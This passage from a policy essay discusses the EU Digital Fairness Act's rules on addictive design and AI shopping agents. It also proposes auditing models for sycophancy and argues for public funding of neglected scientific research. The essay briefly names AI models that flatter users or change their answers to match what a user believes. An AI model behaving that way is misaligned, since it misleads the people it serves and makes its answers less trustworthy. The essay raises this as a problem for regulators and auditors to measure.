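| Reaches the training goal? | Partly, by forbidding dependence as a "service goal" | No | Not directly, though test results may count as evidence |

Some European politicians think the proposal is too weak. The Belgian MEP Kathleen Van Brempt complains in The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* that an "off" switch hidden in the settings puts all the responsibility on users, when addictive design is meant to undermine their choices. Her group wants such features to stay off until people ask for them. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) similarly argue that manipulative and addictive designs follow predictably from engagement-based business models, so the law should cover the full range of such practices. Even a default of "off"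 would only regulate particular features, and companies would still have an incentive to find new ones.

The fines would be large enough to notice. At 6%, a company earning $50 billion a year, as OpenAI said it was in October, would owe $3 billion. The Commission could impose the fines in large cross-border cases under a companion proposal, but Parliament and the member states must first agree on the texts. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) notes that the new duties would apply only 12 months after the law enters into force. The law would also require AI agents that buy things for people to disclose any payment for a recommendation, which addresses paid bias but not flattery.

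A rule that covered the training goal might be fairly simple. It could require the largest companies to tell a regulator which user signals they train on, test how often each new model agrees with users' false beliefs, and explain any increase before release. Requiring models to be truthful would be harder, since it would let officials decide what is true. Checking whether a model changes its answer to suit the user requires much less agreement about the facts. An auditor can ask the same question twice, stating opposite opinions, and compare the answers.

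### Paying for science directly

None of these correctives would do much for scientific research, because a company could pass every test for sycophancy and still spend nothing on malaria. Someone who wants more malaria research can fund it directly rather than hope that companies will spend less on engagement and put the money into research.

In the earlier example, a company chose a companion chatbot that would earn it 3 over a tool for biologists that would earn it 2, although the tool was worth 6 more to society than the chatbot. A subsidy of slightly more than 1 would make the tool the better choice for the company, and society would gain 6. The funder would not have to forbid the chatbot or know how to build the tool, but it would need some idea of which projects have large benefits that the developer can't charge for, and officials may get that wrong.

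Public money is well suited to addressing several of the obstacles Emilia Javorsky describes. The protein database behind AlphaFold was a public good that no single company had much reason to build, and a shared collection of cancer data would be another. Governments can also change what companies earn from a finished drug. Since 2022, the National Health Service in England has paid a fixed annual fee for access to two antibiotics, regardless of how much doctors use them.

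Grants for computing power are less certain to help. If the supply of chips is fixed for the next few years, scientists with more money can get more chips only by outbidding other buyers, and part of the grant will go towards higher prices. A government would do more good by reserving chips for research or helping to build more data centres.

Public funding can also support research on the kinds of AI that Ghosh and colleagues think chatbots are crowding out. A neglected field can recover if a few groups still know how to do the work. Neural network research, for example, survived decades in which most AI researchers preferred other approaches. Funding several such groups costs far less than matching the industry's spending, and it makes it easier for AI research to change direction if the current one proves mistaken.
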